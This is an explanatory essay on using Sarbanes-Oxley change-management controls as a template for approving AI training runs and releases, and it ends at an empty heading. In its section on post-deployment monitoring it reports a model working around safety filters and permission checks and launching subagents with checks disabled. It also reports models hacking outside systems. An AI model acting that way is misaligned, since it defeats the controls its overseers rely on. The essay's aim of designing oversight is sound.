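# Sarbanes-Oxley IT general controls and change management as a template for AI lab approvals

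## What Sarbanes-Oxley requires, and where software changes come in

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a US federal law that holds the heads of listed companies responsible for their published accounts and for the internal processes that keep those accounts reliable, known as internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). Software does most of the calculating behind modern accounts, so companies also need IT general controls (ITGCs), which cover who can access the accounting systems, who can change the programs, how new programs are introduced and how the systems are run. Change management is the procedure for requesting, approving, testing, releasing and recording changes to a live system.

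An AI lab may want to ensure that no employee, however senior, can start a large training run or deploy a model alone. Listed companies have spent more than twenty years working on a narrower version of this problem, ensuring that nobody can single-handedly change the software that produces their financial records.

### Two frauds and a statute

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships run by its own finance chief. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telecoms company, admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of running costs as long-term investment, which let it report profits instead of losses. Senior executives directed both schemes, which is a problem for any controls that mainly bind the people below them. Investors lost billions of dollars when the shares of companies in such scandals collapsed, according to Saylor Academy's *More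 on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. President Bush signed the Act on 30 July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom's admission.

Congress raised the penalties for false accounts, but it also legislated on companies' internal controls, which auditors had relied on for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described this history in the rule that implemented this part of the Act, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003). Auditors once checked transactions in detail. As they moved to checking samples, they had to know whether the company's own controls would catch what the sample missed. An auditor who found a weak control tested more transactions to compensate. After 2002, companies had to report publicly on the state of their controls.

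### Who has to do what

Four provisions that the U.S. Congress wrote into the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* matter here, and they fall on different people.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify, in every quarterly and annual report, that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls and give their conclusions on whether those controls work. They must tell the auditors and the audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) about significant deficiencies in those controls and any fraud, however small, that involves management or anyone with a significant role in the controls.

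Section 404(a) requires each annual report to include management's assessment of whether internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) was effective at the end of the financial year. Under section 404(b), the outside accounting firm that audits the company must examine that assessment and report on it.

Many companies are exempt from 404(b), though not from 404(a). Congress exempted smaller companies, and in 2012 it added certain companies with less than $1 billion in yearly revenue, for up to five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Newly listed companies need neither management's assessment nor the auditor's report in their first annual report. These duties would apply to an AI lab only once it had to file annual reports with the SEC, and they would cover its accounts rather than its models.

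Section 906 is the criminal provision. It requires the same two officers to attach a written statement that the report complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet these requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so wilfully (*Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, Justia, 2021). The statement covers the report's contents and does not mention controls, so an officer who oversees sloppy change management but signs accurate accounts commits no crime under section 906.

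None of the four provisions mentions software or change management. Section 302 comes closest, because it requires the officers to disclose significant changes in internal controls. But that means changes to the controls themselves, such as no longer requiring a second signature on large payments. The statute doesn't address changes to programs, such as a developer rewriting part of the billing system.

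### How the rules reach the software

Sarbanes-Oxley reaches software developers through several other bodies, whose instructions become more concrete and mostly less binding the further they are from the statute.

SEC Rule 13a-15 (eCFR, *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*) defines internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) as a process that gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. This includes keeping accurate records and ensuring that money comes in and goes out only as management and directors have authorised. Management must assess its controls each year against a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that consulted the public on it. A companion rule, Item 308, sets out what management's report must contain. In FindLaw's copy, management may not call its controls effective if it has found even one material weakness, meaning a control failure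 that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. Management must also keep documents that support its assessment.

Companies generally use the internal control framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body. COSO published it in 1992 and updated it in 2013 (FM magazine, *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control*, 2013). The SEC did not make it compulsory, and FindLaw lists Canadian and British frameworks that the SEC also found suitable. But the law firm Perkins Coie thought COSO's might be the only realistic choice for American companies (*SEC Adopts Final Rules Relating to Management's Report*).

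COSO divides internal control into five components:

- the control environment, which is roughly the company's culture and lines of authority
- risk assessment
- control activities, such as approvals and reconciliations
- information and communication
- monitoring

These contain 17 principles, which Corporate Compliance Insights sets out in *Present and functioning* (2014). Principle 11, the one that covers computers, is that the organisation selects and develops general controls over technology. It does not specify a procedure for releasing code.

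The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies, and two of the Board's standards matter most here. *AS 2201* (2007) governs the audit of ICFR under section 404(b). *AS 2110* (2010) covers how auditors identify where the accounts could be wrong, and an appendix lists risks that come from IT. These include unauthorised changes to programs, failure to make necessary changes, and IT staff gaining more access than their jobs need, which breaks down the segregation of duties (the division of a task so that no one person can both make a change and approve or release it). Amendments to both standards take effect on 15 December 2026 but do not change the IT passages. The standards bind only auditors, but companies pay attention to them because auditors will look for whatever the standards require them to.

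The practical details are in industry guides, accounting firms' manuals and company policies. In its 2004 guide, *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley*, the IT Governance Institute noted that the PCAOB stressed the importance of IT controls without going into specifics. The institute used COBIT, its own catalogue of IT controls, to supply them, matching twelve control objectives, including "Manage changes", to the headings in the PCAOB's first standard on the subject. Some readers of an earlier draft complained that it contained too many controls, and others that it contained too few. Most of all, readers wanted to be told which IT controls mattered and how much testing to do. Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB endorsed the guide. Accounting firms also publish their own manuals. KPMG's handbook *Internal control over financial reporting* has a chapter of nearly fifty pages on general IT controls.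 Each company then writes its own policy, which is the document its developers deal with.

People often say that SOX requires separate duties, documented approval and independent testing. The table shows where each one comes from. Independent testing has two rows because the term covers both a colleague testing the software and an auditor testing the controls.

| Familiar requirement | Nearest binding text | Source of the working rule |
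|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot release their own changes | AS 2110, which lists the breakdown of segregation of duties as a risk for auditors to understand | COSO's framework, practitioner guides, company policy |
| Someone approves each change and leaves a record | SEC rules on authorised spending and on documents that support management's assessment | Practitioner guides, company policy |
| Someone other than the developer tests the change | None in the Act, the SEC rules or the two auditing standards | Practitioner guides, company policy |
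| An outsider tests whether the controls work | Section 404(b) | AS 2201 |

A lab can adopt the first three without a statute, since they are management practice. But the tickets and approval forms are the easy part to copy. On their own, they don't create the pressure that exists in a listed company, where two named officers sign, an outside firm checks, and shareholders read the result.

COSO's framework covers controls over a company's operations, legal compliance and financial reporting, according to *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* on the PCAOB's site. Section 404 covers only the controls over financial reporting. Training a model is an operation, so even at a listed lab the auditor would not ordinarily examine the approval of a training run.

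### One altered program

Accountants care about code because changing it can misstate a company's revenue. Suppose a company sells year-long subscriptions for $1,200, paid in advance. It earns the money month by month, so its revenue program should count $100 each month. A developer asked to tidy the layout of invoices also alters the routine that counts revenue, and the program now counts the full $1,200 in the month of sale.

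On 1 December the company sells 1,000 subscriptions. The correct December revenue from them is $100,000, and the program reports $1.2 million. Every clerk has typed in the contracts correctly. A supervisor compares the entries with the signed contracts, and they match. An accountant compares the cash records with the bank statement, and those match too, because $1.2 million really did arrive. Everyone has done the job properly, the year's revenue is $1.1 million too high, and every later report that uses the program will be wrong as well. It makes no difference to the accounts whether the developer blundered or wanted to help the sales team reach a bonus target. (Auditors do worry about the second possibility. Under AS 2110 they must presume a risk of fraud in how a company recognises revenue.)

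The manual checks miss the fault because they examine only the program's inputs or the cash, and the fault is in the program itself. ITGCs protect the program. They also give companies a practical benefit, because good change management reduces audit work. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, an auditor can generally treat an automated control as less risky than one that depends on a person, provided that the ITGCs behind it work. If the auditor also confirms that the automated control has not changed since its last test, the auditor may rely on it again without repeating the previous year's tests.

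ITGCs come in four kinds, a division that the IT Governance Institute took from the PCAOB's 2004 standard:

- Access to programs and data: who can open or alter the revenue program, and the price tables it reads.
- Program changes: how an alteration to the existing revenue program gets from an idea to the live system. Change management belongs here.
- Program development: how the company builds or buys a new revenue program, tests it and moves the old data across.
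- Computer operations: whether the right programs run at the right time on complete data. The software vendor TIBCO, in *IT Controls to Consider*, describes the aim as assurance that authorised programs run as planned and that staff look into any departure from the schedule.

The four depend on one another. An approval procedure for program changes does little if the developer also has a password to the live system and can bypass the procedure.

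### The same change, from request to release

In a well-run company the invoice job would go roughly as follows. Details vary, and a small firm will merge some of the steps.

1. The billing manager opens a ticket that describes the new invoice layout, gives the reason for it and names the revenue program as the system it touches.
2. A change manager classes it as a normal change, one that needs its own approval. (A standard change is a routine one with approval in advance; an emergency change is urgent, and some or all of its review comes afterwards.)
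3. The finance manager who answers for the revenue program agrees to the work. For a larger change, a change advisory board, a group that meets to review proposed changes, might advise on the decision or make it.
4. The developer writes the code in a separate copy of the system and has no means of altering the live one.
5. A tester who did not write the code feeds in sample contracts with known answers. A $1,200 subscription should produce $100 of revenue in its first month. It produces $1,200, and the tester sends the change back.
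6. The developer removes the fault and the tester runs the samples again. The finance manager reads the results, compares them with the original request and approves the release.
7. An operations engineer installs the exact version that passed. Many companies use an automatic release tool for this, in which case the developer must not be able to reconfigure the tool.
8. The live system logs the installation. Later, someone outside the development team compares the log with the approved tickets and asks about any change that has no ticket.

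The tester catches the error in step 5 only because they thought to check the timing of revenue on a job that was supposed to be about layout. If they had checked only the invoices, the fault would have gone live with every signature in place. The procedure guarantees that a second and a third person have the chance to look, but not that they will check the right things.

### Preventive and detective controls

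The PCAOB distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud from happening, from detective controls, which find one that has already happened. In the invoice example, the approvals, the developer's lack of access to the live system and the test before release are preventive. The comparison of the log with the tickets is detective. So is a finance analyst's monthly check that revenue has moved in line with the number of subscribers, which would probably have raised questions about that December.

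Either preventive or detective controls are acceptable for the accounts. The definition of a material weakness depends on whether the company would prevent or detect a misstatement "on a timely basis", and under AS 2201 auditors choose which controls to test by how well they address the risk, regardless of kind. This is reasonable for accounts, because if the analyst spots the error in January and the annual report comes out in February, no investor sees the wrong figure. Even after publication the company can issue a correction, though that is painful. Neither kind of control reliably stops or catches two people who collude, or managers who override the controls.

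An AI lab should be more cautious about treating preventive and detective controls as interchangeable, and should rely more on preventive controls when an act is harder to reverse. If the lab discovers an unauthorised training run on the second day, it can stop the run and lose only some computing time. If someone has published a model's files on the internet, the lab can identify who did it from the log, but it can't get the copies back.

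### The AI terms

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A training run is a computing job that produces or changes those weights. Deployment means making a model available for use, and internal deployment means use inside the lab that built it, for instance when staff write code with a new model that no customer has seen. In ITGC terms, a run that creates a model looks like program development, and one that adjusts an existing model looks like a program change. Launching either also involves computer operations, since somebody has to start an expensive job on shared machines. Deployment corresponds to step 7, the release. Internal deployment is harder to match to that step, because staff may be using a model well before anyone in the lab considers it released.

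## How AI labs approve training runs and releases now

A lab can require approval before a training run starts, before its own staff use the new model, and before customers use it. The leading labs publish the most about approving customer releases and the least about approving training runs. This is a problem for anyone worried about a lone insider, because an unapproved run can produce a model that never goes through the later checks.

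Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company looks for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each contains parts of a change-management procedure, but none is a full one, with a ticket and a named approver for each change.

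### Anthropic's two approvers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the main decisions rest on a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than the models in earlier reports. The approval has four steps:

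1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. The two of them send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

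The board and the trustees normally hear about the decision after it has been made. But they must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway. The extra check is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

Two people must approve each report, but a report covers many models, so they don't authorise each change separately. If a new model arrives between reports and is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic publishes an update, usually in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision on how a new model changes the latest Risk Report's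 analysis. That decision is a technical judgement, but Anthropic named no approver in the card's account of the decision to release the model. It gave the model only to a small number of partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic noted that the policy had not required it to hold the model back, so one of its most cautious release decisions was made outside its formal procedure.

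Staff who think someone has broken the policy can report it to any of several recipients, anonymously if they wish. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. This procedure covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the two approvers followed every step but still made a bad decision has no formal appeal, although at least 200 members of staff receive the full Risk Report.

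According to Anthropic's (2026) change log for the policy, the trustees gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. An early example is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for which the evaluation organisation saw passages missing from the public version. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

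### Starting a run, and touching the weights

The policy gives much less detail on training. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy sets no run size above which approval is required and describes no technical lock that would stop a job from starting without it. Anthropic has published who signs off a release, but very little about who has access, which in the invoice example means who can open the revenue program.

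Anthropic's published plans for protecting model weights are more specific. In October 2024 it described a system in which nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a physical security device and get another employee's approval. The employee would then receive temporary access with only the permissions the job required. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. If the system works as described, it is close to what auditors call segregation of duties, and it wouldn't rely on employees remembering to fill in a form.

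But in May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard at that level no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Such an insider is presumably someone like a senior engineer, who knows how the permission system works and is therefore best placed to start a run or copy a model alone. The 2024 plan might well still stop a careless or moderately determined employee.

For models that could automate most AI research, Anthropic's current policy adds a plan to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. This is a detective control, so it would help more against an unauthorised run than against theft of the weights.

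### One day of review before internal use

In early 2026 Anthropic required a check before internal deployment for the first time. Training results for Claude Mythos Preview suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems when staff used it. Anthropic therefore set aside 24 hours to test an early version for signs that it would act against its developers' intentions. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, before the company published the system card in April.

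This is a preventive control at the point where the comparison with ordinary software releases is hardest to draw. But according to the think tank Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which draws on Anthropic's own risk assessment, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had been most concerned about long tasks on networked systems, which it found hard to reproduce in a test. A one-day test is too short to observe what a model does in the second week of a project.

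The July 2026 policy does not require such a review before internal use. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If it deployed such a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. In accounting terms, both are reviews after the event.

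Monitoring after deployment has found problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during internal use. In very rare cases, it started subagents (additional AI agents that handle part of a task) with permission checks turned off. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. They still matter for the design of an approval system because, if AI agents can start jobs on the lab's computers, a rule that stops only employees from launching a run alone does not cover those agents.

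### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group is like a change advisory board in the strict sense, which advises on IT changes but cannot veto them.

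OpenAI conducts most of its reviews before external release. It also reviews AI agents that only staff use, if those agents substantially extend what its models can do. At the highest risk level, it requires safeguards during development.

A structure like this depends on how leaders treat unwelcome advice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The advisory group's rules would have allowed the same outcome whether or not those warnings went through the group.

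The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework describes the governance body only in general terms, so an outsider can't tell who or how many people would have to agree.

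Both documents date from 2025, and the companies revise them from time to time. OpenAI was clearer than Anthropic that the board could overturn a decision. Anthropic was more explicit in requiring two named officers to make the decision together. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's framework included a separate approval step for ordinary large training runs.

### What the law asks about the decision

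Lawmakers have so far let labs choose who approves training runs and releases. The statutes and codes mostly require a lab to write, publish and follow its own procedure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how internal governance ensures that staff follow the procedure. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers would have to publish a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

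A lab that must comply with its own published framework has some reason to keep the framework vague. It can also decide which of its documents the law applies to. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The voluntary policy contains the rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve a Risk Report. Unless the compliance framework repeats that rule, California couldn't easily penalise the company for skipping the approvals.

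New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that both states require a safety framework, risk assessment, risk reduction and publication. Legislators in both states considered requiring developers to use outside evaluators, but the final texts only require developers to disclose whether they used one. Illinois kept the requirement in its own bill, SB 315. In California and New York, a lab therefore has to describe its internal decisions, but no outsider has to check that they happened as described.

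The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, deals more directly with the decision itself. Signatories must decide whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed with developing, releasing or using a model. In an example framework that METR (2025) drafted from the Code and SB 53, the developer compares its risk assessment with tiers it has defined in advance, checks whether its safeguards match the level of risk, and then decides whether to proceed. Because the Code covers development, it comes closer than either state law to requiring approval before or during training. Under the Code, signatories also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk and for giving assurance about it, a division that a bank or a listed manufacturer would find familiar.

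The text most like Sarbanes-Oxley, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require large developers to explain how they use risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally, and it would add two outside checks.

A large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor would have to sign the report. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings.

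The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed reviewer. At least every six months, the reviewer would report on whether the framework was good enough, including for internal use. A company that followed a lax framework perfectly would pass the annual audit, but the reviewer could object to the framework itself. Financial auditors similarly distinguish between design effectiveness, whether a control would work if people followed it, and operating effectiveness, whether they did follow it. The reviewer would also have to report any "material weakness", a term used in financial auditing that the bill's list of definitions leaves out.

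The bill covers insiders mainly through its incident reporting requirements. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access or changes to a frontier model's weights, even if no one was harmed. To know which changes to report, the lab would first have to decide who can authorise them. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and every further day would count as a new violation. But the bill's framework requirements do not include a decision on whether to start a training run. A separate provision would bar large developers from developing frontier models without a current registration, which is a yearly company filing rather than permission for a particular run.

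### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers, which look much like the arrangements for company accounts. The accord gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to a timetable with a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair (2017 to 2020). The dates in the table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

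| Layer of the Accord | Date | Counterpart in financial reporting | What the counterpart has in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), including ITGCs | A recognised framework, usually COSO's, to measure the controls against |
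| Internal team that checks the controls and sees that staff fix faults | 31 December 2026 | Management's assessment under section 404(a), often with help from internal auditors | A public conclusion, which can't be "effective" if there is a material weakness |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work | The accounting firm's report under section 404(b) | PCAOB standards, and PCAOB inspections of the audit firms |
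| Independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | The audit committee | A legal duty to appoint and oversee the auditor |

The four layers match Sarbanes-Oxley well in organisational structure. The external auditor is probably the weakest point, because a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and auditors have no agreed standard to apply. The layers also lack an equivalent of the personal certifications that officers make under sections 302 and 906.

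The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and no penalty for a company that misses a date, though its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will one day become law. Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling it only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

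The first layer's wording matters most for the insider problem. It calls for controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for dangerous biological, chemical or hacking abilities, but not for a second person to approve the run. A lab could build all four layers, pass its audit and still let one senior engineer start a very large job alone, as long as somebody monitored the resulting model. A lab that wants to require a second approver will have to write that rule into the minimum standards due in January.

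### What the Act covers at a listed lab

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which made it subject to Sarbanes-Oxley. Its officers must certify its reports from the start, but the section 404 assessments begin with its second annual report. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, the first assessments would cover 2027 and appear in early 2028, unless the SEC changes the timetable. Section 404 also requires an auditor's report, and Anthropic is too large for the exemptions available to smaller companies.

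Those assessments will cover the systems behind the accounts. At a company that sells access to AI models, these include the price table and the program that measures how much each customer uses. Suppose a lab releases a new model at $5 per million tokens (the short pieces of text by which labs measure use), but somebody enters $50 in the price table. Every bill for that model, and the revenue recorded from it, will be ten times too high. The auditor will want to know who can edit the price table and who approved and tested the new entry, but not whether anyone approved the release of the model itself.

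An auditor likewise treats a $300 million training run as an expense. The auditor checks whether someone with the authority to spend that much approved the computing contract, and whether the company recorded the cost in the right year and as an expense rather than an investment. WorldCom had recorded expenses as investments. A run could pass both checks without the lab's safety staff knowing about it. If a researcher used computers that the lab had already paid for, the run might not even require a spending approval.

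The Act by itself does little to govern approvals of AI training runs and releases, as the examples of Google and Meta show. Both had been publicly listed for years before they signed the Accord, and auditors examined their internal control every year, but both still had to promise separate controls, teams and auditors for their models.

Disclosure rules make the Act slightly more relevant to AI models. SEC Rule 13a-15 also requires listed companies to have disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting important information, not just accounting data, to the people who prepare the company's public reports. Basu cites a Reuters account of Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective investors, which warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that tells investors this needs a way to learn of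 a serious unauthorised run or release before its officers sign the next report. Such a procedure would inform senior staff, but only after the run had started.

A lab's accountants and safety staff may end up sharing one system, the scheduler, which is the software that assigns jobs to machines and records who ran what. A lab has to divide its computing bill between research and serving customers, because the two go on different lines of the accounts, and the scheduler's records are the natural source for that split. If the accounts depend on those records, the usual ITGCs apply to the scheduler, so the company must control who can alter the program and who can edit its logs. The lab would then have a reliable list of every large job and who started it, which it could compare with its approvals, though the auditor would still not ask whether a given run should have gone ahead.

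## Sorting training runs and releases into risk classes

A lab may run thousands of jobs a year, and its staff make thousands more changes to the systems that serve its models. If senior staff had to approve all of these, they would examine very few properly. The lab therefore has to decide in advance which requests get close attention, which get a quick check and which can go ahead under an earlier approval. Financial auditors and IT departments each have a method for this.

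### How an auditor decides what to leave out

Auditors start with the errors that would matter to investors. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Many auditors begin with a figure of around 5% of pre-tax profit, although SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, for example. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors apply the same idea of materiality to a company's controls as to its accounts, and work downwards:

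1. They consider the accounts as a whole, and the controls that affect the whole company, such as oversight by the audit committee.
2. They pick out the accounts and disclosures that could contain a material error. Size counts, but so do complexity, exposure to fraud and changes since the previous year.
3. For each one they ask "what could go wrong?" Revenue might include sales that never happened, omit sales that did, or record a sale at the wrong value.
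4. They find the points in the company's processes where such an error could arise, often by following one transaction from start to finish through the same software that employees use.
5. They choose the controls that deal with those points and test them.

The subscription company's altered program overstated the year's revenue by $1.1 million, which is 5.5% of pre-tax profit if that profit is $20 million. The revenue program is therefore in scope, and so are the controls over who can change it. The program that prints staff name badges is out of scope because no fault in it could make the accounts materially wrong. The auditor doesn't need to test whether developers get approval before changing it.

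Under AS 2201, a system comes into scope because something in the accounts depends on it, and auditors don't list IT risks separately. The IT Governance Institute's 2004 guide took the same approach and deliberately left out controls that only made operations more efficient. Auditors still have to watch for connections between systems. If one administrator password opens both the badge program and the revenue program, that password is in scope.

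Auditors judge a weak control by the error it could let through, even if no error has yet occurred. A lab should likewise class a training run by the worst result it could plausibly have, rather than the result the requester expects.

Materiality itself is harder to borrow. Auditors measure every error in dollars, and an account can generally be overstated by no more than the amount in the books. A lab has no common unit for harm and no such ceiling. It would have to write its own list of material outcomes, for instance:

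- someone copies a model's weights out of the company
- a model with dangerous hacking skills reaches users without safeguards
- someone trains a powerful model that nobody else knows about
- an AI agent gains control of machines that nobody is monitoring

The lab can then identify the systems involved, which would include the scheduler, the storage that holds the weights, the tool that releases models to users and the settings that limit what agents can do. Its careers page would be out of scope.

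### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Auditors decide on scope a few times a year, but IT departments have to sort changes every day. Many departments use the standard, normal and emergency classes from the invoice example. These classes come from ITIL, guidance on running IT services that the British government began publishing in the late 1980s. A standard change must be low-risk, well understood and fully documented. An emergency change might end an outage or close a security hole.

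Companies can pre-approve a type of change after it has gone well several times. Suppose machine failures often stop a lab's training runs, and engineers restart them from the last saved copy of the model. At first, each restart is a normal change. After several have gone well, the engineers write down the exact steps, the conditions under which they apply and how to undo them. Someone then assesses the risk of the whole procedure once. If the person with authority over such changes approves it, engineers only need to record later restarts. The approval no longer holds if anyone alters the procedure, and a sensible lab would also suspend it after a failure. Each company decides how many successful repetitions to require.

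The approval covers a written procedure, not an engineer or a system. "Restart the run from its last saved copy, with the same code, data and settings" is narrow enough for software to check, while "maintenance on the run" could cover almost anything. Narrow wording matters for a lab worried about lone insiders, because one person can make a standard change without anyone else reviewing that particular change first. A second person has approved only what the written procedure allows.

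ITIL's change classes mix risk with urgency. Standard and normal changes differ mainly in risk, while an emergency change is defined by its urgency and may be trivial or very dangerous. A lab should therefore assign every emergency change a risk class, even if most of the review happens after the change is made. The normal class is also too broad for a lab, since it could include both a reworded error message and the release of a new model. The lab could split it into ordinary changes, which one informed approver can handle, and high-risk changes, which go to senior approvers or a change advisory board.

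### Compute as the dividing line

The obvious way to classify a training run is by its compute, the total number of calculations it performs. The lab can estimate compute before the run starts, and the scheduler can measure it during the run and stop the job at a limit. Compute is also harder to dispute than a forecast of what the model will be able to do. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days to reach that threshold, so a lab would not cross it by accident.

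But a run can be well below that threshold and still produce one of the best models in the world. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. If Anthropic had reserved its strictest review for runs above 10^26 operations, most of those models would not have received it.

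"Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. But according to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the low figures also include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant.

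A lower threshold would catch more runs, but it would need frequent revision as algorithms improve. It could also miss the runs that turn an existing model into a much more capable one. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so small gaps may mean little, but a lab can't assume that adjusting a model is less risky than creating one.

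Under any threshold, staff can split one large job into several that each fall below it, so the lab should add linked runs together.

backslashN saw Kaplan's figures as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A lab classing its own runs is in a better position than a foreign inspector, because it also knows the starting model, the training data and the purpose of the run. It can still use compute, but in one direction only. A very large run should always count as high-risk, while a small one should get a lower class only if nothing else about it is worrying.

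### Five other criteria

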